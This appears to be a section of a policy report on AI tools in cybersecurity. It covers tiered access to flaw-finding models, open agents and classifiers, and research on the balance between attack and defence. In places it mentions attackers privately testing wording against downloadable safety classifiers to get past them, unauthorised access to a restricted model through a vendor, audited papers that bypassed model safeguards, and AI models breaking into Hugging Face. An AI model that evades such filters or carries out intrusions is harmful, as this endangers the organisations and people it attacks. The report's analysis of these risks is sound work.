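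Users of a monitored service can also lose access for reasons outside their control, whereas nobody can switch off a model they have downloaded. According to Anthropic, the US government issued an export control directive in 2026 to suspend all access to two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Successors to both are now available, but a hospital that had built its defences around either model would have had to find a substitute.

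### Tools released openly

Teams in the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US military's research agency DARPA, released their systems for anyone to use after the final in August 2025. They had built agents that find and patch flaws in open-source software without human help, and the organisers tested these by planting flaws in real programs. In the final, the seven finalists' systems together found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61%. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 a task.

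In the competition, the systems fixed about four of every five planted flaws they found, while maintainers have fixed about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic has reported to them. Much of the gap comes from who decides whether to accept a patch. The competition tested finding flaws and writing patches, which AI had already made quick, and a patch counted if it passed the organisers' checks. In an open-source project, a volunteer has to read the patch, make sure it breaks nothing else and take responsibility for it afterwards.

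Trail of Bits, a security company that came second in the challenge, now works with OpenAI on Patch the Planet, a programme meant to relieve the volunteers. Experts check each finding and test a patch before the maintainers see it.

| Effort | Flaws | Fixes | Fixes as a share of flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge final | All planted flaws | Patches that passed the organisers' checks | 61% |
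| Patch the Planet | 1,885 issues in 65 projects | 458 patches accepted by maintainers | 24% |
| Anthropic's open-source scans | 5,087 reports to 680 projects | 629 patched | 12% |

OpenAI's *Daybreak* reports that maintainers accepted 458 of the 661 patches that Patch the Planet produced, or 69%, which suggests that they welcome a tested fix more than a report alone. The comparison with Anthropic is loose because OpenAI's 1,885 issues include findings that nobody had yet validated, and because 65 projects that work closely with the experts may be more responsive than 680 that only receive reports.

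Patch the Planet also shows that a developer can restrict a tool while publishing its output. OpenAI keeps control of the model, and every accepted patch is public. For agents that find flaws, this provides much of the benefit of openness, because the patches protect people whether or not they could have run the agent.

Anyone can download the competition's systems, so nobody can count their users. The systems need a language model, which the user has to supply, and an attacker who used a commercial one would leave a record with its provider. The Italian and Swiss warnings in November named open agents such as CyberStrikeAI and ARTEX, none of which came from the competition. One explanation is that the competition's systems read a program's source code and return a patch, whereas CyberStrikeAI attacks live systems. An attacker could still use the part that finds flaws, and would have little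 reason to disclose it.

AI companies have also shared parts of their restricted tools. In June, Anthropic offered trusted security teams, on request, the software that helps Glasswing's partners find flaws. OpenAI has published the design of its own system for finding and fixing flaws. Neither release includes the model, but sharing the harness around it becomes riskier as open-weight models improve, because attackers can combine the two.

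Another kind of open release is the safety classifier, a model that checks whether a request or an answer breaks a set of rules. Meta publishes the Llama Guard series with open weights, and in October 2025 OpenAI did the same with gpt-oss-safeguard, which applies a written policy supplied by the user. A small company can add one of these classifiers to its own AI product without training a model.

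Attackers can also download the classifiers and test their wording in private, and experiments with attackers who adapt to a filter suggest that many will get past it. OpenAI's design partly addresses this because each company writes its own policy, which attackers don't have. The protection is weak, though, because most companies forbid much the same things. For their strongest models, Anthropic and OpenAI run the filters on their own machines, where each attempt leaves a record. The published classifiers are therefore most useful to organisations that would otherwise have no filter.

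### The dispute over tiered access

Saxe objects to restriction partly because open-weight models lag only briefly behind closed ones, and partly because he thinks publicly available AI favours defenders. He argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their software before they release it. He thinks skilled attackers have less to gain from AI because they can already break into any organisation they choose. He adds that attackers had not transformed their methods after several years of access to AI that could help them deceive people.

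Saxe's last point is dated because he made it on 1 July 2026, before the Italian and Swiss agencies warned that agents let people with little skill or organisation attack many systems quickly. None of the Swiss attacks caused significant disruption, so his view that there is no crisis still stands. But his argument is about skilled attackers and doesn't cover less skilled ones.

Saxe also wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models. Otherwise, he argues, much of the democratic world's infrastructure will depend on models under indirect Chinese control. Hugging Face's use of a Chinese model during its July investigation shows how such dependence can arise. Saxe concedes that stronger American models would help attackers, whose activity no provider could see, but he considers dependence on China a much greater danger. He supports this judgement with an analogy and no measurements,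 and a reader who fears ordinary criminals more than a foreign state could reasonably rank the two dangers the other way.

Anthropic and OpenAI don't dispute that the capability will spread. OpenAI wrote in its action plan this spring that advanced hacking skills were unlikely to stay concentrated, and in September it called the present a narrowing "defender's window". Both companies and *Asymmetry by Design* argue for restriction on the grounds that a temporary lead is worth having if defenders use it.

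The length of the lead depends on which estimate is right. If open-weight models trail by three to six months, the lead that began with Mythos Preview in April ended between July and October. Under Anthropic's June forecast, it would end between December 2026 and June 2027. Patch counts on Anthropic's dashboard suggest that either lead would be too short for maintainers to patch open-source software. From early September to early November, they patched about 26 of the reported flaws a week. At that rate, they would need more than three years to patch the remaining 4,458, not counting new ones. Anthropic says it reports the most serious flaws first, so the remaining risk should fall faster than the number of unpatched flaws.

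These figures weaken the claim that the head start has been well used, but they don't show that wider release in April would have been better. Finding flaws was not the bottleneck for the open-source projects, and more users with a flaw-finding agent would have added to their backlog. Wider release would also have given attackers the same agent while nearly all of those flaws were unfixed. For this kind of tool, restriction did little harm to open-source defenders and gave them some extra time, most of which they couldn't use.

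An organisation can use a better tool the same day for work that doesn't depend on a maintainer, such as investigating a break-in or writing detection rules. Blocking this work protects people only to the extent that the same filter also stops intruders, so the critics of restriction have the stronger case here. The companies seem to have come to a similar view, since the Defense Access tier and Daybreak Blue both cover such work. Saxe had asked for capable closed models to be widely available with monitoring, and the lower tiers now come close to that, except that they require vetting.

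The vetting still excludes people. Glasswing chose partners by how many others relied on their code, which is a sensible way to select software makers but left out most of the organisations that buy the software and have to run it safely. Saxe lists the weaknesses that let attackers into most networks, among them exposed administrator pages, logins without a second check, and software with known flaws. His list partly weakens his own argument, because a small clinic needs a person, rather than a restricted model, to install an old update. Neither open nor restricted release provides that person. OpenAI's partner services come closer to doing so, if the clinic can afford them.

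Restriction also has to prevent unauthorised access and misuse, and its record is mixed. At least one group got into Anthropic's restricted model through a vendor. Neither company has reported a vetted member using its access for crime, but this is weak reassurance because the companies hold the logs and decide what to publish from them.

The same problem affects nearly every figure the programmes have produced. Anthropic surveyed its own partners, OpenAI chose which totals to display, and the customers who praise Daybreak in OpenAI's announcements are also OpenAI's business partners. Critics also choose which figures to cite, and one of them, VulnCheck, sells information about software flaws. Nobody has compared the participants with similar defenders who lacked the tools, so it isn't known whether the programmes reduced break-ins.

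The companies could easily have made such a comparison. Anthropic admitted about 50 organisations in April and 150 in June. The second group could have served as a rough comparison for the first during the two months before it joined, although it included more utilities and hospitals. If both groups had recorded how quickly they fixed serious flaws, the difference would have given a first estimate of how much the restricted model helped. OpenAI's pilot with US public bodies offers another chance, because only some members of the sharing centre will take part at first.

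## Audits of research practice and the judgement of experts

### Papers on AI agents that attack

University researchers also build AI agents that attack computer systems, usually for penetration testing, and their papers are a public record of what they did with the code. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) audited 54 of these papers, published from 2023 to 2026. They found 35 in a database of academic publications and the other 19 by following citations to two early papers. One of the two was their own, so they were auditing a field they had helped to start. Happe classified every paper, two AI models did the same as a check, and both researchers reviewed the disagreements.

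| Release decision | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Source code published | 21 | 39% |
| Attack prompts printed, but no code | 6 | 11% |
| Code withheld or access limited for security reasons | 4 | 7% |
| No statement | 23 | 43% |

Researchers acknowledged the danger of misuse in 31 papers (57%) but reported a concrete measure against it in only eight (15%). In 49 papers (91%), they described precautions that kept the agent from doing damage during the experiment. In nine papers, they got past an AI model's safeguards, but they did not report telling the model's provider in any of them.

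The researchers who released code or prompts gave defenders slightly more help. Eleven of their 27 papers contain some countermeasure, counting general advice, compared with seven of the other 27. In four of those seven, the only concrete measure was withholding the code. The four-paper difference could be due to chance, and most of the other 27 papers did not mention release.

In 39 papers, researchers justified their agents by citing a shortage of penetration testers or the need to make security testing more widely available. Other people need access to the agents for either problem to be eased, but at least 18 of the 39 papers do not report publishing the code.

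Six leading security conferences now reserve the right to reject papers on ethical grounds. One of them, USENIX Security, requires researchers to describe how they reduced the potential harms or to list those that remain. Happe and Cito doubt that such rules will change much, since a few paragraphs of discussion can satisfy most of them. They want conferences to ask directly about release conditions and advice for defenders. This seems sensible because the 23 silent papers would then have to state a decision.

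The audit does not support a ban on publishing code. It did not examine whether criminals had used any of the 21 published agents. Only one paper reported new flaws, and the rest mostly automated known attacks, which ordinary precautions can often stop.

### Attack and defence papers in AI security

Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, counted a different kind of work, papers about attacking or protecting AI systems themselves. Zhang classified the studies cited in 16 review papers from security and machine-learning venues and, after removing duplicates, found 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. In 15 further surveys that allowed a comparison, the average ratio was 2.15 to 1.

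The first ratio depends heavily on which reviews Zhang included. One, on attacking models without seeing inside them, cites 172 attack papers and five defence papers. Another, on mathematical guarantees of robustness, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. Before duplicates are removed, the overall ratio is 1.40. It falls to 1.10 without the first review and rises to 1.92 without the second. Attack papers outnumber defence papers in every case, but by an uncertain margin.

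The imbalance is also greater in security venues, where Zhang counted 189 attack papers and 90 defence papers, than in AI venues, which had 332 and 297. Zhang attributes the imbalance to the different standards the two kinds of work face. An attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model, while a defence has to withstand many attacks without making the system much slower or less accurate, which Zhang argues makes attack work easier to publish and better rewarded. That is plausible, but Zhang did not measure acceptance rates, funding or careers. Companies also keep many of their defences private, which makes the published record look more one-sided than practice is.

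Defences deserve some of the stricter standard they face, because researchers have repeatedly broken ones that looked strong when they were published. A weak filter that people trust can leave them worse off than no filter. Conferences could still accept defences that work only under stated conditions, much as they accept attacks that work only under favourable ones.

Zhang's figures are a reason not to make defence research harder to publish than attack research. They are a weaker reason for a company to publish the filter it currently uses, since researchers can study a method without having the version that protects customers. Zhang also accepts that the shortage may be partly in the engineering needed to turn defences into working products, which more papers would not fix.

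### What practitioners do and what they think

For *How It's Made*, Teuwen, Zambon and Allodi (2026) ran workshops in which 60 participants, mostly master's students, wrote rules to detect network attacks. Three professionals did the same exercises. Together they produced 3,146 valid rules, and experience made little difference to the quality of the rules. Many participants struggled to write rules that worked on traffic they had not seen.

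The comparison is weak because it included only three professionals. Still, it is encouraging for public rule collections, which accept contributions from people with varied experience. Outsiders may be able to improve published rules, but Teuwen and colleagues cite earlier research in which most of the network rules studied were never updated after release.

Public collections of YARA rules, which describe patterns in files, have a similar problem. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (2026) found that a few central sources dominate sharing and that updates spread slowly, so many collections are closer to archives than to current protection. *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (2026) used the Sigma collection and one from the software company Splunk, and noted that outsiders rarely get access to the rules companies write for themselves. Companies may keep these rules private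 because they fear attackers, but they may also lack the time to prepare them for others to use.

None of these studies asked security staff or open-source maintainers whether they favour sharing rules or restricting AI tools. The questionnaire in the workshop study tested knowledge, such as how a network protocol keeps data in order. Maintainers of the Linux kernel and curl have described their experience of AI-generated reports, but the people who speak publicly may be those with the heaviest workloads. A useful survey would ask about rules and flaw-finding agents separately, since someone could reasonably want to share one and restrict the other.

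### Arguments about attack and defence

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collected scholars' arguments about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. The list has nine arguments for each side, and the rows below are not matched pairs.

| Advantages for defenders | Advantages for attackers |
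|---|---|
| They design the systems being fought over | They need only one success |
| They can limit the damage and recover | They choose whom to attack |
| They can watch their own networks | They choose when to attack |
| They can install as much computing power as they can afford | They choose what to aim for |
| Attackers must get past every layer of protection | Targets are easy to find |
| Defenders outnumber attackers | Defenders must keep systems running reliably |
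| Attacks take time | Defenders have more bureaucracy |
| Attacks risk retaliation | Defenders repeat the same weaknesses in many places |
| Most attacks are illegal | Many systems depend on the same few components |

Lohn considered how AI at several levels of ability, from an unreliable assistant to a system better than any human expert, might strengthen or weaken each argument. CSET's summary concludes that there is no single answer, because attackers and defenders have many goals and many ways to reach them. It adds that a defensive advantage is "far from guaranteed". Lohn did not weigh the arguments against each other and called the assessments preliminary, so having nine arguments on each side does not show that the sides are evenly matched.

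Three of the arguments depend especially on who has access to tools. The first is that defenders outnumber attackers. When one defender discovers an attack, others can receive a new rule or signature, often automatically. Attackers who share a technique risk revealing it to defenders. Lohn expects defensive AI agents to gain from sharing in the same way. This advantage supports publishing rules, although the small overlap between commercial threat feeds suggests that defenders now use only part of it.

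Defenders can also install more computing power than intruders. A company can run a large model on its own machines and give it access to everything on the network. An intruder has to run a small model on the victim's computers or send data out to a larger one, and either may raise an alarm. The company therefore has an advantage even if both sides have downloaded the same agent. This is a reason to publish agents that investigate alerts, but not agents that search open-source code for flaws, because an attacker can run those on their own machines.

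If attackers need only one success, a head start is worth more to defenders when both sides tend to find the same weaknesses. In Lohn's example, a strong defensive agent finds and closes a million weaknesses, while a weaker attacking agent finds only a thousand. The attacker wins if any of its thousand is missing from the defender's million. If both search at random, then even if the defender has closed 99.9% of all the weaknesses, the attacker has about a 63% chance of finding at least one that is still open. If the defender instead finds everything the attacker does, the attacker finds nothing open, so restricting the best model to defenders works much better. The duplicate reports from Samba suggest that real searches overlap a good deal but not completely.

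Lohn also warned that controlled access could divide defenders, leaving some customers with weaker tools than others. Releasing attacking agents widely would let more companies test their products realistically before selling them, but it would also make attacks easier for people with little skill.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reached a similar position in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries. They noted that the methods behind strong defences, such as automated searches for flaws, also help attackers, and that overly broad restrictions can slow defenders. In their view, the balance depends partly on choices about access to models, research funding and standards for using AI.

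They also pointed out that there are no standard ways to check the quality of AI security tools, so a hospital or power company may hesitate to use even a freely published one, while a criminal can use an unreliable tool and try again if it fails. Part of their assessment is already out of date. In February they knew of no real attack that a general-purpose AI system had carried out from start to finish, but OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Their caution that a rise in recorded attacks may partly reflect better detection still applies.

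### Cheaper attacks and poorly resourced organisations

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that the overall balance between attackers and defenders matters little to what they call trailing-edge organisations, which have old software and few security staff and are slow to install updates. They cite UK government figures in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% used two-factor authentication, a second check at login.

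Many such organisations have escaped attack because skilled criminals are scarce and have better targets. Murphy and Stone expect AI to change this by doing much of the work, letting less skilled people attack, and making attackers harder to identify. Suppose, for illustration, that a criminal has a 2% chance of extorting $20,000 from a small firm, an expected return of $400. An attack that costs $1,000 is not worth launching, so the firm is safe even with poor defences. If an AI agent cuts the cost to $50, the attack becomes profitable. A free security tool that halves the criminal's chance of success still leaves an expected return of $200, well above the $50 cost. To make the attack unprofitable, the tool would have to cut the chance to below 0.25%.

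Murphy and Stone's main examples are from 2017. The WannaCry attack spread through computers that lacked a patch Microsoft had released about two months earlier. The credit-reporting company Equifax missed one old server when it patched a known flaw, and intruders took records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax was a large company with security staff, so its case is better evidence of disorganisation than of a lack of money. The Swiss cases support the prediction that AI agents will exploit basic weaknesses, but they don't show a shift towards small firms.

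Free tools help these organisations less than they might seem to, because a company still has to connect the tool to its own mix of systems, pay to run it and act on what it finds. Murphy and Stone expect tools that review code to be easier to adopt, but those mainly help companies that write software. Organisations that buy their software benefit more from their suppliers having a good tool than from being able to download it themselves. Online services that the supplier updates are especially useful because the customer has nothing to install.

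Murphy and Stone recommend that governments subsidise security services for smaller organisations without specialists, or provide those services directly. This addresses the lack of staff, but it draws on the same limited pool of specialists and cannot spread as fast as software, so they also suggest supporting training. They want consumers to be able to sue companies that lose their data through negligence, although they doubt this would change the behaviour of the smallest firms.

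### Where the experts agree and differ

These experts agree that attack and defence share many skills, and that organisations often take longer to install patches than suppliers take to write them. But their agreement is not independent confirmation, because Murphy and Stone drew on Lohn's analysis and on an earlier edition of Bengio's report. Lohn cautions against overstating the overlap between attack and defence. Some defensive measures, such as rewriting unsafe code and requiring two-factor authentication, do not help anyone attack.

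Lohn disagrees with Murphy and Stone about whether AI will help small organisations catch up. Lohn thinks that widely available expert-level AI could let them protect themselves as well as the best-defended large companies, and might make them harder targets because they have fewer systems to defend. Murphy and Stone expect old systems and a shortage of staff to delay the benefits. The disagreement is largely about whether an agent can install and run defences safely without supervision. If it can, publishing a good one could help a small clinic a great deal, but otherwise the clinic would still need someone to do or supervise that work.

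Experts also differ on whether defenders can find nearly all the flaws in a system. Murphy and Stone cite a 2019 model by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe in which extra effort on both sides first favours attackers, because the two sides rarely find the same flaws. At high levels, extra effort favours defenders, who eventually find nearly all of them. Defenders can reach that point only if the system stays the same, but companies keep adding new code. Anderson's analysis of rare bugs is less hopeful for defenders, since an attacker has so many to choose from. Counting the new flaws AI finds in repeated searches of unchanged software would help to settle this.

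Two people could accept the same estimates of how many attacks a published penetration-testing agent would prevent and cause, and still disagree about releasing it because they differ on whose protection should come first. The agent may help a bank with a security team while making attacks easier against a clinic that has nobody to run it. In choosing its partners, Anthropic put reducing total harm ahead of helping such a clinic directly. Murphy and Stone are most concerned with organisations like the clinic, while Saxe is more worried about democratic countries depending on Chinese models.

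The result also depends on whether one counts organisations or people. Murphy and Stone stress that much of the harm from a break-in falls on customers and the public, through stolen identities or interrupted services, and that companies have little reason to consider this harm when they set their security budgets. A small hospital may count for little in a list of organisations, but thousands of patients may depend on it.
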